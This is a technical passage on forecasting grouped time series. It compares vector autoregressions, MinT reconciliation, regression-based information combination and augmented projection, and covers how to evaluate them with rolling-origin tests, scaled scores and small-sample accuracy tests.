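| Bertani and colleagues, simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bertani and colleagues, tourism | Yes, with screened lags | Yes | Yes |
| Bertani and colleagues, Walmart | Yes, but it diverged | Yes | No |
| Wickramasuriya, simulations and tourism | No | No | Yes |
| Lütkepohl, simulation, unemployment and inflation | Yes | No | No |
| Hendry and Hubrich, inflation | Yes | No | No |
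| Monti and Van Keirsbilck, inflation | No | Yes | No |

Only the tourism test by Bertani and colleagues compares the two approaches on real data, and they designed the joint method that ranked first. Its 157 windows overlap heavily and cover a single country, so they provide much less independent evidence than 157 separate tests would. The result is a good reason to try a joint model with shrinkage on similar data, but it is weak evidence about collections whose series are linked in other ways or have much shorter records.

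## Using reconciliation and multivariate models together

MinT can only change forecasts that don't add up. If a VAR forecasts the regions and the total is the sum of those forecasts, MinT leaves them unchanged. Combining the two methods therefore requires a second source of forecasts, such as a single-series model for the total or separate VARs for different regions.

In the two-region country, the VAR forecasts 62 and 32 for the regions, which sum to 94, while the single-series model for the total forecasts 100. With the exact error covariances, MinT keeps the VAR's forecasts, because the errors of a correct VAR are unrelated to anything in the past, including the gap of 6 between the two totals. Variance scaling ignores the covariances and spreads the gap across all three forecasts, giving 63.7 and 32.8 for the regions and 96.5 for the total. Over a long run, this raises the sum of the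 three MSFEs from 252 to 254.4. Reconciliation therefore cannot improve a correct joint model's forecasts, and the wrong weights can make them worse. It can help if the joint model misses information that the other forecasts contain.

### Reconciling regional VARs

The United Kingdom publishes national output every quarter, but publishes output for its 12 regions only once a year, with a delay of about 12 months. Blagov and Krause forecast each region's annual growth with a quarterly Bayesian VAR. They estimate the missing quarterly regional figures along with the VAR's coefficients.

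Two conditions tie these estimates to the published data. A region's annual growth must be close to a weighted sum of its growth in seven quarters, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. The weights sum to 4, so steady growth of 0.5% a quarter gives 2% a year. In each quarter, national growth must also be close to the average growth of the regions. This second condition relies on the published national figure, which does not exist for future quarters, so the regional forecasts no longer add up to the national one.

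The quarterly estimates also help with MinT's error covariance matrix, W. Blagov and Krause estimate it in four steps:

1. They fit the VAR to the data up to a given quarter and forecast the next eight quarters.
2. They add one quarter of data and repeat.
3. They compare the forecasts with the VAR's later estimates of the quarterly regional figures, which gives a set of forecast errors.
4. They calculate a separate W for each horizon from these errors and use it to reconcile the next forecasts.

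For 13 series, the sample covariance matrix needs at least 13 errors to have an inverse. Collecting them takes 13 years with annual errors but a little over three years with quarterly ones. Blagov and Krause prove that their estimate converges to the true W if the quarterly estimates are good approximations of the true figures.

In a short record, the quarterly errors contain less information than their number suggests, because the four errors in each year depend largely on one published annual figure for the region, and the same VAR produces both the forecasts and the figures used to judge them. But this collection has only one aggregated series, and therefore only one gap. In its regression form, MinT needs just one coefficient per region, so scarce data matters less than the size of W implies.

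The method reconciles each simulated future separately. If the VAR also contains series outside the hierarchy, such as unemployment, it then treats the reconciled output figures as observed and revises its forecasts of those series to match.

The test covered 1990–2019. Each year had four forecasts for the current year and four for the next. The table shows the error after reconciliation divided by the error before it. The distribution score is the continuous ranked probability score, which is the energy score for a single series.

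| | Current year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, average of 12 regions | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Root mean squared error, range | 0.98–1.04 | 0.93–1.40 |
| Distribution score, average of 12 regions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Distribution score, range | 0.92–1.01 | 0.79–1.20 |

Blagov and Krause conclude that reconciliation improved both point and distributional forecasts, although the point forecasts were slightly worse on average. The distributional forecasts improved more clearly, with statistically significant gains in eight regions for the current year and four for the next. Blagov and Krause explain that individual simulated futures can be far from adding up, but that averaging thousands of them removes most of the inconsistency. Reconciling each one therefore changes the distribution more than its centre.

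The error rose most, by 40%, in next year's forecast for the North East. The significance tests could not detect this because they tested only for improvements. One possible cause is that the model gives all 12 regions equal weight in national growth, although London's economy is many times larger than the North East's. MinT then forces the forecasts to satisfy an equation that the real data satisfy only roughly.

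A comparison with a simpler method supports this explanation. Blagov and Krause also constrained the VAR's future national growth to equal the average of the regions, without using W. For the North East, MinT's error was only 3% higher than this method's, so the constraint seems to have caused most of the loss of accuracy. MinT still produced better distributions than the simpler method in most regions, which suggests that its weights helped.

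### Separate VARs for the German states

One large VAR is not always the best joint model for producing the forecasts to reconcile. Germany's largest states publish their own data on industrial production, orders and employment, which could improve forecasts of their output. But adding only two such indicators per state would triple the number of state series in the VAR. The prior would then have to shrink the coefficients more strongly, which could remove the benefit of the new data.

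Blagov and Krause therefore fitted five smaller VARs. Three covered North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, with eight or nine series each. The fourth covered Germany as a whole, and the fifth covered the remaining 13 states together with national indicators. They compared these with a single VAR that included all 16 states and used only national indicators.

The separate VARs use different information, so their forecasts are more likely to be inconsistent. The largest gap between the direct forecast of national growth and the weighted average of the state forecasts was more than 0.3 percentage points. Reconciliation was the only practical way to make the forecasts consistent, because no single model contained all the states.

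This table compares the two approaches after reconciliation. A ratio below 1 favours the separate VARs.

| | Average ratio, 16 states | States where separate VARs were better |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, current year | 0.86 | 15 |
| Root mean squared error, next year | 1.03 | 7 |
| Distribution score, current year | 0.95 | 9 |
| Distribution score, next year | 0.73 | 14 |

For the current year, the error fell from 1.08 to 0.57 percentage points for Baden-Württemberg and from 1.06 to 0.86 for North Rhine-Westphalia, but rose from 1.05 to 1.13 for Bavaria. The state indicators mostly describe current conditions, so it makes sense that they helped less with point forecasts for the following year.

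These ratios compare two sets of reconciled forecasts, so the table does not measure the benefit of reconciliation. Blagov and Krause attribute the lower errors mainly to better base forecasts. The state indicators cannot be the only reason, because point forecasts for the current year also improved for the 13 smaller states, which had no indicators of their own. Their VAR was smaller than the single large one, which may have helped. The evaluation covers only nine years, 2011–2019, and uses revised data that forecasters did not have at the time.

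### When the forecasts already share information

Reconciliation improves forecasts less when the base forecasts come from models that already share information. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (Li, Zhou and Pitt, 2026) tested this with US deaths at ages 20 to 90. The series add up over time rather than across regions, since monthly deaths sum to annual deaths.

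They used two versions of the Lee–Carter model, in which the logarithm of mortality at each age equals a typical level for that age plus a common index multiplied by the age's sensitivity to it. The first version fits separate models to the annual and monthly data. The second is a joint state-space model, in which a single hidden monthly index drives both. The joint model still gives two different forecasts for each year, one direct and one from adding up the months, because the annual and monthly equations have their own levels and sensitivities.

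The following figures are mean absolute percentage errors in annual mortality rates, averaged over forecasts one to five years ahead. The forecasts were made at the end of February for the years 2015–2019.

| Models | Direct annual forecast | Sum of monthly forecasts | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 7.06% | 6.73% | 6.28% |
| Joint | 6.73% | 6.12% | 6.36% |

For the separate models, the reconciled forecasts were more accurate than either of the original forecasts. For the joint model, the reconciled forecast was usually between the two originals in accuracy, and so worse than adding up the monthly forecasts. Li, Zhou and Pitt explain that the joint model has already pooled the annual and monthly information. Their weights probably contributed too, because they used only error variances. Two forecasts driven by the same index tend to make similar errors, which a diagonal W ignores.

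The weights can also be out of date. By the end of October, the forecaster knows the deaths for ten months of the year. The separate monthly model then predicted the annual rate with an error of 2.4%, and reconciliation raised the error to 3.7%. The weights came from errors in forecasts made before the year began, when the monthly forecasts were much less accurate, so they gave the annual forecast too much influence. A forecaster who updates forecasts during the year needs weights that reflect how much of the year is already known.

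A joint model that leaves out important relationships has more to gain. Caporin, Girolimetto and Lopetuso (2026), in *Multivariate GARCH and portfolio variance prediction*, study this for financial risk. A GARCH model predicts the variance of returns from recent returns and recent variances, and the multivariate kind also predicts covariances. For a portfolio split equally between two shares,

portfolio variance = ¼ × variance of share 1 + ¼ × variance of share 2 + ½ × covariance.

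The portfolio weights are known, so this is a linear constraint like the sum of two regions. A model of the portfolio's own returns forecasts its variance directly, and the multivariate model forecasts it indirectly. Caporin, Girolimetto and Lopetuso find that reconciliation helps most when the multivariate model is misspecified. This agrees with the two-region example, where MinT could not predict any part of a correct VAR's errors.

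### Combining single-series forecasts by regression

Nguyen and colleagues also pass information between series without fitting a VAR, using information combination, which regresses each series on the base forecasts of all the series. Each base forecast summarises the whole history of one series in a single number, so the number of coefficients does not grow with the number of lags. For the 112-series Australian tree, each equation has 113 coefficients, including a constant. A VAR on the 77 regions with 12 lags would have 925 per equation.

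This is still too many for least squares in most records, and the base forecasts of related series are often nearly collinear. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use ridge regression. Let X be a table of past base forecasts and Y a table of the values that followed, with one row per month and one column per series. The coefficients are

B = (X′X + νD)⁻¹ X′Y,

where ν sets the strength of the penalty. D is a diagonal matrix containing the diagonal of X′X, which adjusts the penalty for the different scales of the base forecasts.

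The resulting forecasts add up without any further adjustment. The proof is short:

1. Write M for (X′X + νD)⁻¹X′. The coefficients for each series are M times that series' column of Y.
2. M depends only on the base forecasts and the penalty, so it is the same for every series.
3. In the two-region country, the total's column of Y is the sum of the regional columns. M times the total's column is therefore the sum of M times each regional column.
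4. The total's coefficients thus equal the sum of the regional coefficients. All three equations apply their coefficients to the same base forecasts, so the new forecasts add up too.

The same argument works for any exact sum, and setting ν to zero gives the proof for least squares. The base forecasts need not be unbiased or include every series, but every equation must have the same predictors and the same penalty.

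A regression with one predictor shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the predictor's sum of squares is 100, and its products with the north and the south sum to 60 and 20. Its products with the total must then sum to 80. The coefficients are:

| Method | North | South | North + south | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ridge, penalty of 100 in every equation | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
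| Ridge, penalty of 100 for the regions only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Separate lasso for each series | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Multivariate lasso | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The separate lasso subtracts the same amount from each estimate and stops at zero, so the estimates no longer add up. The multivariate lasso shrinks a predictor's coefficients in all the equations by the same proportion, or drops the predictor from all of them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that its forecasts also add up, so it can be used to discard poor base forecasts entirely.

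They also prove that the forecasts still add up if the forecaster rescales the series before the regression and converts the forecasts back afterwards. Rescaling changes how much the large totals influence which predictors the multivariate lasso chooses. Including a constant also preserves the sums. With a constant, the ridge penalty pulls the forecasts towards the historical averages, which themselves add up, rather than towards zero.

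### The tourism test

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on the 112 monthly series, starting with 120 months of training data. They forecast up to 12 months ahead, moving forward one month at a time until November 2019. They chose the penalty by testing 200 values on the last 40 months of the training data. The base forecasts came from automatic ARIMA models or exponential smoothing (ETS).

The table gives the change in MSFE relative to the base forecasts, averaged over the 12 horizons. The ridge version includes a constant and does not standardise the series.

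| Method | ARIMA: all series | ARIMA: country | ARIMA: regions | ETS: all series | ETS: country | ETS: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +34.2% | +59.1% | 0% | +20.6% | +34.4% | 0% |
| Least-squares reconciliation | −2.4% | +0.7% | −4.8% | −1.1% | −0.4% | −2.9% |
| Variance scaling | +13.7% | +28.2% | −4.0% | +8.3% | +15.7% | −2.6% |
| MinT with shrinkage | +6.0% | +16.1% | −5.7% | +4.8% | +10.4% | −3.2% |
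| Information combination, no penalty | +341% | +300% | +411% | +2,778% | +2,403% | +3,516% |
| Information combination, ridge | −9.9% | −6.3% | −14.1% | −7.0% | −7.0% | −7.1% |

The version without a penalty failed because it had to estimate 112 coefficients per series from little more than 112 months. The earlier formula for normal predictors implies that estimating this many coefficients from 120 observations would multiply the MSFE by about 17. The same regression with a ridge penalty was the best method in the table.

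MinT's poor overall result comes from the national total, which accounts for about half of the average MSFE with ARIMA. MinT improved the regional forecasts but made the national forecast worse, because the regional errors tended to go in the same direction. If they had been uncorrelated, the regional forecasts would have summed to a national forecast with an MSFE of about 119, in the paper's units. The actual figure was 696, compared with 438 for the direct national forecast. Variance scaling assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, so it relies far too much on the regional sum. Shrinking the covariances in MinT has the same effect to a lesser degree.

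Nguyen and colleagues suggest shrinking MinT by applying a ridge penalty to the 35 coefficients in each equation of its regression form, instead of shrinking the whole covariance matrix, but they did not test this.

The headline improvement of 9.9% is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of several versions, which differed in the penalty and in how they scaled the data. The six versions with a constant lowered the average MSFE by 1.1% to 9.9% with ARIMA base forecasts and by 4.6% to 7.0% with ETS. All six therefore beat MinT, but picking the best one afterwards makes the advantage look larger.

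With ARIMA, ridge beat the multivariate lasso at every level on average. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that most base forecasts contain a little useful information about other series. Tourists often visit several places on one trip, so the forecasts for neighbouring destinations are also highly correlated, which makes it hard for the lasso to choose between them. With ETS, the lasso was slightly better for the national total.

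The choice of base model still affected accuracy. The ETS base forecasts had an average MSFE about 5% lower than the ARIMA ones, but the ARIMA forecasts combined by ridge were more accurate than the ETS base forecasts. Combining the ETS forecasts gave the most accurate results.

Like MinT, information combination cannot recover information missing from every base forecast, as the lead-lag example showed. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that users can add other forecasts to the pool of single-series forecasts. A forecaster could add forecasts from a small VAR on a few important regions, and the regression would determine their weights.

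### Adding new series to reconcile

Another way to bring in missing information is to create new series. Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)*, extend reconciliation to series that need not add up to anything. The method has three steps:

1. The forecaster forms new series, called components, as weighted sums of the original ones.
2. The forecaster makes base forecasts for the original series and the components, usually with separate models.
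3. The MinT formula adjusts all the forecasts until the components equal the same weighted sums of the original series. The forecaster then keeps only the forecasts of the original series.

The original series serve as the bottom level, and the weights replace the ones and zeros in the summing matrix. Ordinary reconciliation is therefore the special case in which the components are the totals planners already need.

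Yang and colleagues prove that, with unbiased base forecasts and a known W, the method never raises the error variance of any original series. Adding components never raises that variance either, even when they outnumber the series. A new component helps only if its forecast error contains information that the existing forecasts do not.

In the most favourable example, all the base forecast errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Using as many principal components as series then halves every error variance, the same gain as averaging two equally good forecasts with uncorrelated errors. Yang and colleagues call the example artificial because the error in a weighted sum is usually correlated with the errors in its parts.

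A component can help in the earlier three-region example, where the south and the west follow the north in opposite directions and MinT has nothing to reconcile. Add the component

c(t) = b₁(t) + b₂(t) − b₃(t).

The effects on the south and the west no longer cancel, and c's own past predicts 17% of its variance. Ideal MinT divides the forecast of c equally between the south and the west, with opposite signs. This lowers the MSFE of each region from 1 to 0.82, while the VAR lowers it to 0.36.

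Different weights can bring the results much closer to the VAR's. If the north's weight in c is 10 instead of 1, c's past mostly reflects last month's northern figure, and MinT can lower the MSFE of each follower to just above 0.36. Yet c's own past now predicts only 2.5% of its variance, so the most useful component is not the easiest to forecast. An automatic procedure could miss such a weak pattern, because c's correlation with its previous value is 0.15, which is within the ±0.18 limits for ten years of monthly data.

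Principal components would not help here, because each of the three looks like noise on its own. Almost any random set of weights would do better.

### Comparison with factor models

A factor model also uses principal components, but before forecasting. It summarises all the series in a few common factors, then predicts each series from past values of the factors and of the series itself. Linear augmented projection adjusts forecasts after they are made, so it can also improve a factor model's forecasts.

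Yang and colleagues compared ARIMA with a factor model in a simulation with 70 series and 400 observations from a three-lag VAR. Without adjustment, the factor model was more accurate. Adding components improved both methods. One step ahead, adjusted ARIMA forecasts needed fewer than 70 components to become more accurate than the unadjusted factor model, and with 300 components the two adjusted methods were equally accurate. At longer horizons, the adjusted factor model remained more accurate.

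The method did not improve a VAR with the correct lags, whether the coefficients were known or estimated. Yang and colleagues conclude that it mainly corrects misspecified models and does not reduce errors in estimated coefficients. The correct VAR was the most accurate method overall, even when its coefficients were estimated.

That ranking may partly reflect the simulation's design. Its coefficients came from a VAR fitted to 70 Australian tourism series. With three lags, each equation has at least 210 coefficients, and the tourism data cover only 264 months. So many of the estimated links between series were probably noise, but they became real links in the simulated data. A VAR can therefore improve forecasts more in the simulated data than in the tourism data.

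The type of component mattered more on real data. Yang and colleagues forecast the 77 tourism regions with exponential smoothing, beginning with 84 months of data and making 169 forecasts at each horizon. Even one or two principal components gave a statistically significant improvement. All 77 principal components were significantly better than 200 random ones. Adding random components to those 77 brought little benefit, because a larger W is harder to estimate.

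The second test used 122 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2023. ARIMA forecast these better than the factor model did, the reverse of the simulation. ARIMA adjusted with principal components had the best average rank. Its improvement over plain ARIMA was significant at one and six months but not at 12. Using only a few components made the forecasts worse at six and 12 months, and using more than 122 also tended to increase the errors.

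These results do not show how much the method adds to ordinary reconciliation, because the tourism test left out the state and national totals. Those totals are also weighted sums of the regions and could have served as components. Yang and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could use both kinds of component together, especially if the regions are related in ways the official hierarchy does not reflect.

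Li, Hu and Kang (2026), in *REGAIN*, choose which components to add by searching for the weights that most reduce the error after reconciliation, rather than for components that vary a lot or are easy to forecast. A pretrained model forecasts every candidate, so the search doesn't need to fit a new model each time. They keep a component only if it improves the reconciled forecasts on data held back from the search. In tests on Beijing air pollution and Australian tourism, these components could improve both ordinary multivariate forecasts and forecasts of grouped series. The gains were largest when the components captured uncertainty that the original series and their totals had left unexplained.

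## Testing the choice on held-out data

Forecasters can test whether a VAR or reconciliation works better for their own collection of series by forecasting from earlier dates, using only the data available then, and comparing the forecasts with what happened next.

### A rolling-origin test

In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster picks a date (the origin), fits every method to the data up to that date and forecasts the following months. The forecaster then moves the origin forward and repeats the process. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) explains that a single origin gives only one evaluation point, while successive origins cover different seasons and changes in level or trend.

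With a record of 168 months and a first training window of 120 months, moving the forecast origin one month at a time gives 48 one-month forecasts and 37 twelve-month forecasts. The twelve-month forecasts provide much less information than 37 independent forecasts would, because at most four of them cover non-overlapping periods.

The spacing of the origins matters too. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses 48 origins, a week apart, to forecast 30 days of demand for 38 houses. This gives 54,720 forecasts per method, but the 359-day test period contains fewer than 12 non-overlapping 30-day periods. All the origins fall on Sundays, so the next-day scores cover only Mondays. Similarly, with monthly data and origins 12 months apart, the next-month scores would cover only one calendar month.

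Before scoring, that study's code checks that every method has forecasts for the same houses, origins and horizons. The check is worth copying because if a VAR fails to converge in a few difficult windows and the forecaster drops those windows only for the VAR, its average score will look too good.

The training window can grow with each forecast origin or keep a fixed length. *The cost of ensembling* reports that most practitioners prefer a growing window for short series because it uses all the data. A fixed window adapts faster if relationships change and better suits the usual significance tests.

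The evaluation has to repeat every data-dependent step inside each training window, including seasonal adjustment, screening for lagged links, choosing the number of lags and the penalties, and estimating MinT's error covariances. It is easy to miss one. *4Cast Lab* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its forecasting application left three such steps outside cross-validation. Later versions recompute missing-value estimates, outlier limits and the selection of predictors for each split of the data.

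The damage from one missed step can decide the comparison. Suppose a forecaster searches 100 useless, unrelated lags for the one most correlated with the target:

- If the search uses only the first 120 months, the chosen lag typically raises the error variance in the last 48 months by about 6%.
- If the search uses all 168 months, the same procedure appears to lower it by about 3%, because the lag was chosen partly for its luck in the test months.

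The forecaster can set a penalty without looking ahead by running a smaller rolling test inside the training window. Nguyen and colleagues choose their ridge penalty this way. They estimate the combination weights on the earlier part of the window, forecast the next month, move forward one month and repeat, then keep the penalty with the lowest average squared error. They then re-estimate the weights on the whole window.

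Choosing the best method by its score on the test months also inflates that score, as *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) warns. If five methods were equally good and their average scores had independent errors of 3%, the best of the five would look about 3.5% better than it is. Forecasts of the same months have related errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it is still a reason to compare only a few methods.

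### The methods to compare

Five methods are enough to show where an improvement comes from:

1. *Univariate bottom-up:* single-series models for the bottom-level series, summed.
2. *Univariate with MinT:* the same models plus single-series models for the totals, reconciled with shrunken covariances.
3. *VAR:* a VAR with shrinkage on the bottom-level series, summed.
4. *VAR without cross-lags:* the same model with every effect of one series' past on another set to zero.
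5. *Reconciled VAR:* the VAR's bottom-level forecasts and the single-series forecasts of the totals, reconciled with MinT.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Univariate with MinT against univariate bottom-up | Value of the direct forecasts of the totals |
| VAR against VAR without cross-lags | Value of the lagged links |
| VAR without cross-lags against univariate bottom-up | Effect of shrinkage, joint estimation and other differences in fitting |
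| Reconciled VAR against VAR | Information in the direct forecasts that the VAR misses |
| Reconciled VAR against univariate with MinT | Value of replacing the bottom-level models when reconciliation is available anyway |

Without the fourth method, a forecaster could credit cross-lags with a gain that came from shrinking noisy own-lag coefficients. The forecaster should choose that method's remaining penalties afresh, since the best amount of own-lag shrinkage may change once the cross-lags are removed. If the planner needs probability forecasts, a sixth version with independent shocks, like the one Bertani and colleagues tested, shows how much modeling the correlation between shocks helps.

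A VAR's residuals can be much smaller than its forecast errors, as the earlier example of 20 series showed. If W were estimated from those residuals when reconciling the VAR, MinT would give the VAR's forecasts too much weight. Estimating W from the errors of a small rolling test inside the training window avoids this.

### Scoring each level

For point forecasts that have to add up, squared error is the natural measure. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) shows why with two products whose demands are independent and have the same skewed distribution with a mean of 2. These are the best forecasts under three measures:

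| Measure | Each product | Sum of the two | Best forecast of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 |
| Absolute percentage error | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 |

Only forecasts that minimise expected squared error add up, because only they are means. A percentage error therefore penalises a method for being coherent. The commentary raises the same objection to scaled absolute errors, which *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023) recommends, but it accepts absolute errors if the forecast distributions are symmetric. That may be nearly true of monthly nights in a large region, but it is not true of daily sales of one product in one shop.

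Squared errors need scaling, or the national total will dominate the comparison. One way is to divide each series' squared errors by the average squared error, over the first training window, of a simple forecast such as the value from the same month a year earlier. Each series must have the same divisor for every method.

Scaling can create the opposite problem. In the 112-series Australian tree, a plain average of the scaled errors gives the 77 regions 69% of the weight and the country less than 1%. Averaging within each level and reporting the levels separately is better. If the planner needs one figure, each level should be weighted by how much it matters to the decisions.

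To check whether a method gets the risk in the totals right, the forecaster can use the continuous ranked probability score for each total and the energy score for the bottom-level series jointly, since point scores cannot measure this. According to the commentary, the logarithmic score is a poor choice here because a distribution in which the series don't add up to their totals can score better than the true one.

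Counting how often outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals is easier to explain but needs more data. If ignoring correlated shocks cuts the coverage of a 95% interval to 89%, as in the earlier example, 48 months would contain about five misses instead of two or three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### Is the difference more than luck?

The usual test of equal accuracy comes from Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano in 1995. At each origin, the forecaster calculates d, the score of one method minus the score of the other. With n origins, the statistic is

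DM = √n × (average of d) / σ̂,

where σ̂² estimates the variance of d, including the effect of correlation between nearby origins. Scores for different regions at the same origin are also related, so the forecaster should average over the level first. Seventy-seven regions and 48 origins then give 48 values of d, not 3,696.

Errors of forecasts made h months ahead overlap. One surprise affects up to h successive errors, so the values of d are correlated and the original test finds differences too often. A common correction, which *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) writes out, multiplies the statistic by

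√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n].

For 37 twelve-month forecasts, the correction factor is 0.69, so a statistic of 2.5 falls to 1.7. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) compares the corrected statistic with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, whose 5% critical value here is 2.03.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, recommend another approach for small samples. They estimate the variance as

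σ̂² = γ₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − j/M) γⱼ, for j from 1 to M − 1,

where γⱼ is the covariance between values of d that are j origins apart, and M is the whole-number part of √n. This estimate is itself uncertain, so they raise the 5% critical value from 1.96 to

1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³, with b = M/n.

With 48 origins, M is 6 and the critical value is 2.34. The formula also works for other choices of M. For 37 twelve-month forecasts, setting M to 12 covers the whole overlap and raises the critical value to 2.95, but the test loses some power.

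In their simulations with 120 forecasts and strongly autocorrelated errors, a test that ignored the autocorrelation rejected equal accuracy in 13% of cases where it was true, instead of the intended 5%. The new version rejected it in close to 5% of such cases, even with 40 forecasts. The theory assumes a training window of limited length, so a fixed window suits the test. It also allows one model to contain the other, as a VAR contains the version without cross-lags.

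Allowing for autocorrelation in d can change a conclusion. Coroneo and Iacone compared professional forecasts of current-quarter US unemployment with a forecast of no change, over 40 quarters from 2007. Successive values of d had a correlation of 0.67, and allowing for this lowered the statistic from an apparently decisive 2.83 to 1.81, which is not significant even at the 10% level.

Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that a naive forecast can produce such persistent errors that it is harder to find a significant improvement over it than over a better forecast. If the persistence is stronger still, the test rejects equal accuracy even when it is true. Plotting the loss differential d over time before testing can reveal the problem.

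The same kind of test works for probability scores. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, find that the test remains reliable with few forecasts. For more than two methods, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the model confidence set, which compares all the methods at once, without a benchmark.

Even a valid test may have little power. In the two-region country, a VAR with known coefficients lowers the northern MSFE from 75 to 72. If the shocks are normal, d has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 30. With 48 origins, an ordinary 5% test would detect the gain only about one time in nine, and the test statistic would average 2 only after nearly 400 months. In the lead-lag example, the VAR lowers the southern MSFE from 1 to 0.36, and the statistic would average 2 after about 17 months. An insignificant result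 from a short test is therefore stronger evidence against a large gain than against a small one.

### Grigoletto's bootstrap

Records that are too short for a long test also leave the coefficients uncertain, and ordinary prediction intervals usually ignore that uncertainty. Grigoletto (2015), in *Comparing density forecasts of aggregated time series via bootstrap*, uses artificial records to include it. He compares three forecasts of a total: a VAR on the components, separate autoregressions for the components, and an autoregression for the total itself. For the VAR, the procedure is:

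1. Choose the number of lags with a version of the Akaike criterion corrected for small samples.
2. Fit the VAR twice by least squares, once forwards in time and once backwards, so that the second version predicts each month from the months after it. Keep the residuals of both.
3. Start from the last observed months and run the backward model into the past, adding residuals drawn at random. Repeat this to create 1,000 artificial records, and refit the model to each. The average difference between the new coefficients and the original ones estimates the bias of least squares. Subtract it, but reduce the correction if it would make the model explosive.
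4. Create 2,000 more records with the corrected backward model. Fit the forward model to each and correct its bias.
5. Forecast from the last observed months with each of the 2,000 models, adding random residuals as future shocks.
6. Sum the components in each simulated future. The 2,000 totals form the forecast distribution.

Steps 1–5 are then repeated for each component separately and for the total. Running the model backwards makes every artificial record end with the observed values for the most recent months, so the forecasts start from real data. The coefficients still vary as they would between records of this length.

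The bootstrap does not replace held-out data. Grigoletto still ranks the three methods by comparing their forecasts with later outcomes. A forecaster with one short record can use the bootstrap to see how much the forecasts vary when the model is refitted to artificial records. If the VAR's point forecasts of the total differ widely between these records, estimation error is a serious problem. But the artificial records come from the fitted model, so the bootstrap cannot detect a missing variable or a structural break.

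In the simulations, each method started with 100 observations and forecast from 100 successive origins, in 200 data sets per process. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to forecasting the total directly:

| Process | VAR, 1 step | VAR, 3 steps | Separate components, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent autoregressions, identical dynamics | 1.006 | 1.004 | 1.001 |
| Two autoregressive series with strong cross-effects | 0.843 | 0.957 | 1.012 |
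| Two moving averages with strong cross-effects | 0.892 | 1.017 | 1.010 |
| Two moving averages with weaker cross-effects and correlated shocks | 0.996 | 1.015 | 1.001 |
| Five independent series with very different dynamics | 0.787 | 0.914 | – |

The point forecasts followed the theory, but the methods ranked differently on their intervals. For the fourth process, the one-step-ahead 95% intervals failed a coverage test in 14% of data sets with the VAR, 15% with separate components and 10.5% with the direct forecast. Grigoletto concludes that forecasting the total directly is generally a safe choice for intervals. The evidence is modest because each percentage comes from 200 data sets and has a standard error of two or more points.

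He also applied the procedure to US consumer price inflation with four components and ten-year training windows. These are the root mean squared errors one month ahead, in percentage points:

| Test period | VAR on the components | Separate components | Total directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1983 | 0.449 | 0.424 | 0.387 |
| 1984–2004 | 0.280 | 0.256 | 0.259 |
| 1984–2014 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.359 |

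The VAR, which had no shrinkage, was the worst in every period, with an MSFE 17–35% higher than that of the direct forecast. For 1970–1983, Grigoletto prefers separate components if the intervals matter most, because only their intervals passed the coverage test at the 1% level. But the p-values were 0.031 for separate components and 0.009 for the direct forecast, which is little evidence of a real difference.

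### Signs that a method is failing

Average scores can hide faults that are visible in the coefficients or individual forecasts. The most serious fault in a VAR is an explosive root, which makes forecasts move ever further from average. Checking coefficients one by one does not reveal it. If two regions each have an own-lag coefficient of 0.8 and a cross-lag coefficient of 0.25, every coefficient is well below 1, but the largest eigenvalue of the coefficient matrix is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, so if both regions start 10 above average, the VAR forecasts them to be 18 above it a year later. Common causes of an explosive root are a trend left in the data, a structural break and a window too short for the number of coefficients. Modelling changes instead of levels, or shrinking the coefficients more, usually helps.

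Coefficients that change sign between windows suggest that the link is noise, that it has changed, or that two predictors are nearly interchangeable. Successive windows share almost all their data, so the comparison should use windows that don't overlap. One reversal proves little, even then. In the two-region country, the south has a real effect on the north, but estimates from the two halves of a ten-year record would have opposite signs about 11% of the time.

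When a VAR fits the past much better than its rivals but forecasts no better, it probably has too many coefficients. The earlier formula for estimation error gives the loss to expect from this. If the actual loss is much larger, a change in the relationships between the series is a more likely cause, and plotting the errors by date may show when it happened.

Forecasts can also be good at the bottom level but poor for the total, often because the bottom-level errors have the same sign, as in the Australian tourism test. In simulations, Wickramasuriya found that bottom-up forecasts did worse than least squares and variance scaling reconciliation when the shocks were positively correlated. Shared shocks may be unavoidable, so it is useful to compare the summed forecasts with a direct forecast of the total. If the direct forecast is clearly better, the bottom-level models are missing something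 predictable, such as a common trend. Adding past values of the total to their equations or reconciling the forecasts may recover it.

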